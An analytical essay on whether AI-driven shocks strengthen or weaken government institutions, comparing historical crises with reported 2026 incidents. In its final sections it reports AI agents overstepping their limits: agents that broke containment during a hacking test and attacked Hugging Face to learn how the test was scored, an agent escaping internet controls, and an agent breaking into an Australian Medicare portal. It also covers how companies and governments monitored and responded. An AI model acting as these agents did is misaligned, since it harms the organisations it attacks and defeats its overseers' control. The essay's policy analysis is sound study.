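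Restricting developers therefore depends mainly on agreement among politicians. Polarization could obstruct that agreement even if the public would comply with anything Congress passed. For example, a party with 53 senators would need seven from the other party to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. With those seven, a bill could pass even if the rest of the other party, and most of its voters, distrusted the government. Job losses could make those seven votes harder to find if they led to the replacement of moderate legislators, as import competition did.

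The pandemic evidence applies to the measures in the bottom half of the table, which are mostly for emergencies in which earlier controls have failed. A country with low trust might therefore prevent a disaster about as well as any other but cope much worse once one had begun. Switching off a service that millions use is an intermediate case. The company can do it in minutes, but customers who rely on the service for work or companionship may press politicians to restore it, particularly if they doubt that the danger was real.

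### When distrust of AI companies helps

Distrust of the government and distrust of companies can have opposite effects on regulation. People who distrust a company's promises have a reason to want outside checks on its systems. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety adequate priority. About three-quarters or more of each group thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, as saying members of Congress will be more afraid of offending voters over AI than of the industry's campaign money.

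Distrust is most likely to help when there is a specific bill, voters can see how their representatives voted, and the bill takes decisions away from the companies. Distrust may also protect a regulator from pressure to accept a company's own account of an incident like the one in the disputed-logs example.

Distrust of AI companies could weaken the response to dangerous AI in some circumstances. Companies are often the first to know that a system is dangerous, and people who distrust them may dismiss a true warning as marketing. Voters may also support the measures that punish the industry most visibly, even if those measures do nothing about secret training runs. Regulators need companies to report problems early, but companies may avoid doing so if they expect every report to cause a public outcry.

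People who distrust AI companies also need an alternative overseer they would accept. Axios cites a global survey, published in 2023, in which 49% of Americans were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 86% of people in China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that eight in ten American voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but voters were split over who should oversee it. The technology industry was the most popular choice at 28%, followed by state governments at 26% and Congress at 24%.

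## When crises strengthen institutions

Voters who cannot agree on who should oversee AI might agree after a disaster. Americans got federal deposit insurance only after thousands of banks had failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to keep unsafe medicines off the market after a poisonous one killed about 100 people in 1937. The hopeful view is that disruption from weaker AI would lead to similar reforms.

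### From a disaster to a law

The best-known account of how crises strengthen institutions comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarizes it. Problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately, and a policy window is a short period when somebody can bring them together. A visible harm can open the window, but a law is likely only if a proposal is ready and the people in power are willing to pass it.

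Birkland calls a sudden event a potential focusing event if it is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and to officials at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. In his earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Passing a law is harder, and Birkland now stresses that an event does not guarantee any change.

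Concentrated harm gets more attention than scattered harm. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place, so aviation has more focusing events than road traffic. Two crashes close together have more effect than either would alone. An AI system that shut down every hospital in a city for a day would probably do more to strengthen regulation than small frauds that caused the same total harm over a year.

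A crisis can also bring in people who previously had no say. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who helps decide it. If AI companies and a few sympathetic officials had such a monopoly, a disaster might end it by drawing in legislators who had left the subject to them.

### Why people might respond to visible AI

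In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) says he thinks many stories about AI catastrophe wrongly assume that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. He calls this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and traces it partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a small team that builds an AI in a basement and sees it become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate that project because nobody would know about it. People are much more likely to notice a technology that companies sell to millions of customers and keep improving for years.

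Barnett's evidence came from 2023. That year, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain held a summit on AI safety, and leading scientists signed a statement about extinction, even though AI had so far done little harm and had little effect on the economy. Barnett expected regulation to become stricter as AI improved, because gradual progress would give researchers time to demonstrate how systems fail, and officials often listen to experts. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

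The executive order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) reported that no government had made a serious response by that August. It quoted an AI policy adviser's impression that Congress generally did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Barnett's forecast has years left to run, but the attention of 2023 did not produce a lasting American law on the most powerful models. (Governments have since had to respond to several incidents caused by AI.)

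Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that if AI gains dangerous abilities suddenly, the risk will never look much more obvious than it does today, and the people already worried about catastrophe will have to do most of the work to prevent it. If progress is continuous, he says, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, giving companies commercial reasons to fix them. Far more people will then work on the problem, and those who started early can concentrate on what the newcomers are likely to miss.

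One objection is that companies mostly fix the faults their customers can see. If a company keeps adjusting a system until complaints stop, the remaining faults may be hidden ones, and AI would then look safe just as it was becoming more dangerous. Shlegeris replied that ordinary users do notice when a product's aims differ from theirs, as many have with social media feeds. Both could be true, since users can tell when a chatbot flatters them but not whether it would behave differently if it controlled a data centre. Years of useful service might also persuade people that warnings about AI were alarmist.

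Some writers think that no disaster is necessary. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the blog The Real AI, argues that job losses or smaller incidents could create enough political will, and that dangerous AI would threaten politicians' own lives, unlike most of the hazards they regulate. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. This comparison supports the claim that governments can anticipate a danger, but it gives much less reason to expect that they will then control it. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads.

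### Soares's reply

In early 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, proposed a test of the view that crises strengthen institutions. He advised people worried about AI to try to improve government policy on biological risks, because he saw the pandemic as a practice run. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) concluded that their efforts had achieved "approximately nothing". Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

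The comparison suggests worse prospects for AI, because the pandemic problem should have been easier to solve. In Soares's view, few people had a stake in the risky research, and governments were funding much of it themselves, whereas enormous economic forces favour building AI quickly. He had some sympathy with the reply that worried advisers would be more senior, and therefore more influential, by the next emergency, but he doubted that good advisers have much effect.

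Commenters on Soares's post objected that Covid-19 is a single case, and that governments had acted on the Year 2000 computer bug, asteroids and the security of former Soviet nuclear weapons, in some cases before any harm occurred. One defended Soares by arguing that controlling AI is harder than any of those problems. A commenter from Britain had found the government there easy to influence during the pandemic. Another, who works on institutional reform, wrote that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, so Soares may have judged the effort too soon.

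Later events support that last objection to some extent. In May 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and a pause on such research elsewhere pending a new policy. The order fell short of the global ban Soares had in mind and came five years after the pandemic began. Trump's administration believed that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Many scientists disagreed, and someone who thinks the virus came from an animal market has less reason to see Covid-19 as a warning about laboratories. A warning shot from AI would likewise be less convincing to people who doubted that an AI system had caused the harm.

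### What earlier crises built

Thalidomide is the example closest to the hopeful view. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Her story became national news in July 1962, and less than three months later Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

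Congress could move so quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill. His main concern had been prices, and he lost the part of the bill that would have weakened drug patents. Carrying out the law took much longer, because the FDA had to review thousands of products it had approved since 1938. It began the review in 1966 and finished most of them by about 1984.

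In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads lessons from accidents. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate because another accident at any plant could close the rest. Even so, the institute needed most of a decade to show that it could discipline a stubborn member. In 1987, the government shut the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute then pressed the board of the company that owned it until the company's top managers left.

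Birkland warns against crediting the accident too much for wider changes in nuclear policy. Congress had already replaced the agency that promoted nuclear power with a separate regulator, and by 1974 the industry had lost its political protection. The industry could also argue that the accident showed its backup systems worked, since nobody had died. An AI company whose safeguards stopped an escaping system at the last moment could make a similar argument.

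The Great Depression produced more institutions than any other American crisis in peacetime. Members of Congress had proposed some form of deposit insurance about 150 times since 1886. It became law in June 1933, after roughly 9,000 banks had failed and despite President Roosevelt's doubts. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Confidence had returned before the insurance existed. Roosevelt closed the banks in March 1933 and explained on the radio how they would reopen, and within weeks people had brought back more than half the cash they had been hoarding. But some New Deal agencies did not last. The Supreme Court ended the National Recovery Administration, which had set industry-wide codes for wages and prices, after two years.

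After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. The act tightened supervision of large banks and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. In 2018, Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest rules. Silicon Valley Bank, one of those that benefited, failed in 2023, and in its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed weak supervision as well as the bank's managers. In 2025, the Trump administration told the consumer bureau's staff to stop most of their work and tried to dismiss most of them.

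The times in the table start when each crisis became clear to Americans: the news about Kelsey in 1962, the accident in 1979, the stock market crash of October 1929, the failure of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the declaration of a pandemic in March 2020.

| Institution or power | Time to law or founding | Time to first work | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA control over drug trials and effectiveness | 3 months | 7 months | Still in force |
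| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 9 months | Under 2 years | Still operating |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | Largely halted in 2025 |
| White House pandemic office | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | Almost no staff by 2025 |
| Federal deposit insurance | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | Still in force |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 4.6 years | 4.7 years | Still operating |
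| Monthly Social Security pensions | 5.8 years | 10.2 years | Still in force |

The median time to first work is about three and a half years, close to the four-year delay in the earlier model of reform. An institution that has started work may still be years from doing it well. The two fastest cases avoided the slow task of setting up a new government agency. In one, Congress gave powers to an existing regulator, and in the other, companies acted for themselves. Much of the New Deal's delay was the wait for an election. Deposit insurance became law more than three years after the crash but only about three months after Roosevelt took office.

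If Hobbhahn is right that superintelligence could follow economically transformative AI within six months to three years, these times imply that a typical new agency founded in response to the first large shock would open after dangerous AI had arrived. If the gap were ten years, most of the institutions in the table would have been operating long before dangerous AI arrived.

### Reforms that lapsed after Covid-19

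The pandemic office in the table was established by law but still lost nearly all of its staff within two years of opening. More ambitious plans never became law. The Biden administration's main spending bill originally included about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped the money during negotiations. According to one commenter under Soares's post, supporters had enough connections to get the funding onto the agenda but not enough power to protect it from competing interests.

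In some places, the pandemic left governments with less authority than before. By September 2021, at least 26 US states had passed laws permanently limiting public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. The pandemic had created an opportunity to change the law, but the people with proposals ready and the votes to pass them thought officials had done too much. Internationally, governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to later negotiations.

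In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The country then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. In early February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case of Covid-19, officials authorized the first such test. A small outbreak had prepared the country for a large one less than five years later. People hope a warning shot from AI would prepare institutions in the same way. But the two diseases were closely related, and the same laboratories and kinds of test worked for both.

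### Why famous successes mislead

Thalidomide and the New Deal are famous largely because they led to reforms. Suppose that 20 of every 100 serious crises produce lasting reform, and that people writing about reform know of 90% of those 20 but only 20% of the other 80. They would know of 18 successes and 16 failures, and might conclude that more than half of serious crises lead to reform, although the true rate is one in five.

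It is easy to find crises that did not strengthen institutions. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers. In 2017, hackers stole personal data about roughly 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Five years later, Congress had still not passed a general data security law. In Germany, mass unemployment during the Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in the same year that Roosevelt took office.

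A fair test would take a list of shocks, compiled by someone who didn't know the outcomes, and count how many led to a working institution and how many of those institutions were still working ten years later. The cases here are not enough to estimate that rate, but they suggest what to look for. Most of the lasting reforms had been proposed before the crisis, and were later defended by people who would lose something if the institution disappeared. Millions of depositors and pensioners would notice at once if their protection ended, but hardly anyone outside government would notice the closure of a pandemic office or, probably, of an office that tests AI models.

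*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point about preparation. Its author was alarmed by ChatGPT only because she had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean. She thinks earlier warnings about AI failed partly because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

### Whether the threat unites or divides

In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Besley and Persson offer a theory of when governments choose to become more capable. They start from the historical argument that wars built states. Britain introduced an income tax under pressure from the Napoleonic wars, and the United States introduced one during its Civil War. Besley and Persson think war has this effect because defence benefits nearly everyone, so citizens have a common interest in paying for it.

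In their model, society has two groups, and one of them holds power. The government can pay now to build the capacity to tax later, without knowing how valuable public goods will be by then or which group will be in charge. A much simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the new capacity would raise €100 million from each of two equal groups. If a common threat appears, the €200 million buys protection worth €150 million to each group, so both gain €50 million. Otherwise, whichever group is in power gives itself all the money, gaining €100 million while the other loses the same amount. With a probability p of a common threat and a probability s that the present rulers stay in power, they can expect to gain, in millions of euros,

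50p + 100(1 − p)(2s − 1).

| | Rulers have a 70% chance of staying in power | Rulers have a 30% chance of staying in power |
|---|---|---|
| Common threat 80% likely | +48 | +32 |
| Common threat 20% likely | +42 | −22 |

Rulers who expect to lose the next election should still build state capacity when a common threat is likely, because they will benefit from it in opposition. When politics is mostly a fight over who gets what, they should leave the state weak so that their opponents cannot use it against them. Rules that protect minorities also strengthen the case for building capacity. If whoever won had to share the money equally, the bottom-right figure would be +10 instead of −22.

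Besley and Persson (2010), in *State capacity, conflict, and development*, add the risk of internal conflict, which discourages investment in state capacity. They find patterns across countries that are consistent with the theory, but in the 2009 paper they call the results preliminary and caution against reading the correlations as causal. The model also assumes that capacity never decays, so it can explain why a government would build more capacity after a shock, but not how much the shock had already destroyed.

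Cyberattacks are the harm from weaker AI most likely to unite a country. A locked hospital network endangers patients of every party, and the attackers are often foreign. Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency within a month of the first attack there. But broad support for defending networks does not always protect the agency that does it, especially if the agency also has more divisive tasks. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the American cyber agency, and accused it of censorship because of its earlier work on disinformation.

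Disinformation is more likely to divide people, because they disagree about which claims are false and each party suspects the other of spreading them. If a government creates a body to judge such claims, its opponents can use that body when they win office, as in the bottom-right cell of the table. Fraud with cloned voices may be an exception, because its victims include supporters of every party and few people defend it.

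Whether job losses divide people depends on how widely they spread. If AI mainly replaces young office workers while shareholders and older employees do well, paying for benefits looks like a transfer from one group to another. Job losses from import competition were concentrated in particular places, and those places became more polarized. By 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and many others feared they would be next, so insurance against unemployment and poverty in old age was closer to a common good. Besley and Persson allow for this, noting that their public good could be a broad welfare programme instead of an army. Job losses may therefore have to become very severe before they strengthen institutions, and losses that severe would also do the most damage to public finances in the meantime.

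### More power or a better response

A government can gain authority from a crisis without getting better at handling the danger. Birkland points out that Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, while the commission investigating them did not begin until more than a year later. Much of the act consisted of powers its supporters had wanted for years. The hijackers had succeeded largely because they carried weapons through airport checks and entered unlocked cockpits. Congress addressed both problems, but the attacks also became an argument for many other measures, including the reorganization that weakened FEMA.

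Birkland once believed that a focusing event clarifies the causes of a problem. He now thinks a large event becomes a symbol that groups can use for different purposes. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention. Congress mostly passed the measures that were easiest to pass, which were tougher penalties and funds for school security. After an AI disaster, legislators might likewise choose a measure because it had the votes, regardless of what had gone wrong inside the system.

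Barnett worries more about hurried legislation than about inaction. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties. The law banned bypassing the locks on digital material even when no copying followed, and critics think it discouraged useful security research. A hurried AI law could do similar harm while doing little to prevent catastrophe.

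Attention to a crisis can also lead governments to develop a technology faster. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same main title as the one on The Real AI, describes the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. By the standards of this section, that was a fast and effective response, but its aim was to win a technological race. If a foreign government used AI in a devastating cyberattack, the victim might well respond by funding work to build stronger AI before its rival did. The post also suggests that AI is unlikely to have a single Sputnik moment, because people fear so many different things about it.

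Powers sometimes work against dangers that nobody had in mind when they were created. After the poisoning of 1937, Congress required companies to show the FDA that any new drug was safe before selling it, when it could have just banned the toxic solvent in the medicine. The general rule gave Kelsey the authority to hold back thalidomide more than 20 years later, which a ban on the solvent would not have done.

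After a disaster caused by weaker AI, a ban on the misuse that caused it would probably be the easiest law to pass, but it would do little about dangerous AI. Requiring developers to show that any powerful model is safe before release would cover far more. That requirement would still miss systems that a company kept for its own research, so legislators who wanted to make good use of the opportunity would also need to give inspectors access to models that nobody outside the company had used.

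## How governments responded to incidents caused by AI

Several alarming events in 2026 gave governments a chance to strengthen their institutions before AI did serious damage. A new model was so good at finding security flaws that officials feared what attackers would do with it. OpenAI agents attacked another company, and another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Assessing the two predictions requires knowing whether each event left governments with new staff, laws, money or working procedures, and how much existing capacity it used up.

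### Washington and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could help people repair software or break into it. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and agencies so they could fix their own systems. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), officials began to consider controls after some of these companies warned that Mythos could undermine the security of essential American services. The officials were responding to possible misuse of the model, so this case has no date of harm.

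Governments began with voluntary testing. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This extended an existing procedure, as OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024.

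President Trump was due to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which invited developers to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly reduced that period from 90 days. The order gave three agencies, including CISA, 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It also expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Brennan Center says Mythos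 was part of the motivation for the order, so in this case a warning did lead to a new procedure.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and a version with stronger safeguards called Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. Newsday (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

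In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, a claim it had an obvious interest in making. Its complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

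The directive shows that carrying out a decision can be the easiest part of a response. One letter was enough to take a commercial model away from hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic. Congress had passed no new law for this, and the White House had just disclaimed a general power to approve models. It was much harder to decide when to use export controls this way and on what evidence.

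The ban also reduced others' capacity to respond. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among companies that were starting to rely on such models for defence. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House adds that shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence they would need in a global crisis.

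The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after the directive. In a 26 June letter quoted by the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions could then have access to the model. Also on 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of its own new model at the administration's request.

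Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in all this. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are more worried about the next case. They argue that Mythos was in some ways easy to handle, because a few weeks' warning may be enough for companies to patch their software. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. They also fear that an arbitrary crackdown will discourage disclosure. A developer that found its next model could help people make biological weapons might hesitate to tell officials whose reaction it couldn't predict.

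Most of the lasting changes were procedural. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives a hopeful reading of the June order, arguing that it builds significant institutional machinery even though companies' participation is voluntary. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

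The government response has been weaker on staffing and funding. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that the centre, CAISI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will politicize their findings, though others think it could bring the centre more influence and funding.

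Nothing in that account suggests that AI caused the centre's troubles, so they are not evidence that disruption weakens institutions. They do count against the hopeful view, because after the White House had spent months on policy prompted partly by Mythos, the main civilian office for testing such models still lacked a permanent leader.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

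The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The incident is closer to a warning shot than anything Mythos had done by June, because the agents acted outside their instructions.

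OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings fairly quickly, on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI accepted that its agents were involved, so there was no dispute like the one over the imaginary laboratory's logs. A company that denied everything could have greatly slowed the investigation, particularly since the independent investigators were private organizations without officials' legal powers.

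OpenAI also paused part of its own training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the company's internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

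These pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop even when it is expensive to do so. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what was safe enough to resume, and the summer pause did not prevent the September escape.

The official response consisted mostly of inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the breach in September. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach may not have prompted it. Inquiries can uncover evidence and lead to penalties, but they do not in themselves give a government more specialists or new rules.

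Much of the added capacity to investigate was inside OpenAI. After the attack, the company began searching training and testing records going back to November 2025 for similar incidents. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, uses about 7,000 specialized chips and covers around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, 20 days of searching costs as much as CAISI's annual budget. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents by early October. The company has become better at noticing problems, but its added capacity also fits Hammond's fear that governments will lose ground to the companies they are supposed to oversee.

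Anthropic also disclosed incidents late. According to the Anadolu Agency, the company reported on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 a month before this disclosure, after a dispute about a different problem.

### The Medicare portal

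The search prompted by the Hugging Face attack also uncovered the breach in Australia. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it retrieved non-public data and read parts of the server's program files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

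Emails and text messages later released to the Australian parliament show the delay almost day by day. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except the last, which comes from the government's November announcement.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
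| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It knew of the breach for at least 29 days before sending an email about it, to an address meant for security tips from the public. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He had since concluded that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent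 the email.

Whether Australia learned of the incident therefore depended on the developer. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a law requiring developers to report such incidents, and acknowledged that notifying the authorities was up to them.

The government's response over its own nine days had a different weakness, because a procedure designed for ordinary breaches gave nobody a reason to tell the people who study misaligned AI. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and treated it as an ordinary software flaw. When a minister's adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of information security said no, because the initial work had been on verifying and fixing the problem. That order of work was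 sensible for a small leak of statistics, but the agent had broken into a government system while researching medical spending, which was potentially far more important than the data it took.

The political response was much faster. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already ordered a review when he made the breach public in late September. The hearing followed within two weeks. On 10 November, 61 days after OpenAI's email, he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would test models.

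This plan would extend well beyond portals and stolen data. The recommendations include ways to encourage reports of near misses, and the government is considering requiring companies to manage serious risks from their models. The plan is closer to the general drug-safety rule Congress passed after the 1937 poisoning than to a ban on the solvent that caused it.

However, most of the plan has not yet been carried out. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027. Several of the recommendations quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) are tentative. For example, the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, and officials should explore options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government has also withheld the review, so the public can't read its explanation of the nine days. The head of the Australian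 Computer Society asked where the skilled people were in the plan, which is a fair question given what happened to FEMA after its reorganization.

Australia had also begun its work on AI before the breach. Its AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation earlier in the year. The breach seems to have strengthened an existing case for legislation, much as thalidomide did for Kefauver's bill.

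The response also took up a good deal of time, although Albanese described the incident's direct effects as minor. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight, executives considered whether to retire the portal, and six government bodies took part in the review. Ministers' staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

### The accord, China and Europe

Other measures followed in the same months, though only some were responses to the incidents. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

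The accord asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents had done this over the summer, so those incidents very probably influenced it. However, the accord is voluntary and names neither a common auditor nor a standard testing method, so six companies could pass audits that can't be compared with one another. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move away from the June order and towards industry self-regulation. In October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days.

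The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Until those dates pass, the accord is still only a plan for new procedures.

In September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. The Hugging Face attack may have made such a channel more attractive, but on 2 July, more than a week before the attack began, Chatham House had already described promising signs of talks between the two governments.

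Europe's main measures clearly had causes other than AI incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 had already allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The EU then postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, but the Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, long before Mythos. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties would now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for some products.

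The delay took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but the decision to delay was almost complete before the attack. Even without the delay, the duties would have done little about an agent that escaped from a developer's own tests.

### How well the two predictions did

The three main cases compare as follows, as of early December 2026.

| | Mythos | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
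|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | None before officials acted | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Discovery | Warnings from April | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | By 12 August |
| Disclosure | April | 16 July by the victim; full reports on 26 August | 10 September to the agency; late September to the public |
| First official action | Testing agreements in May | Senate inquiry in September | Portal offline on 15 September |
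| New law | None | None | Bill planned for 2027 |
| New staff or money | None evident | Mostly inside OpenAI | A regulator planned |
| New procedure | Voluntary testing before release | Audits under the accord, in part | Incident reporting planned |

The hopeful prediction was largely right that small incidents would draw attention. Within months, small harms, or just the prospect of harm, led to an executive order, inquiries, a public apology and plans for a regulator. This is also evidence against the view that society will ignore AI until it is too late.

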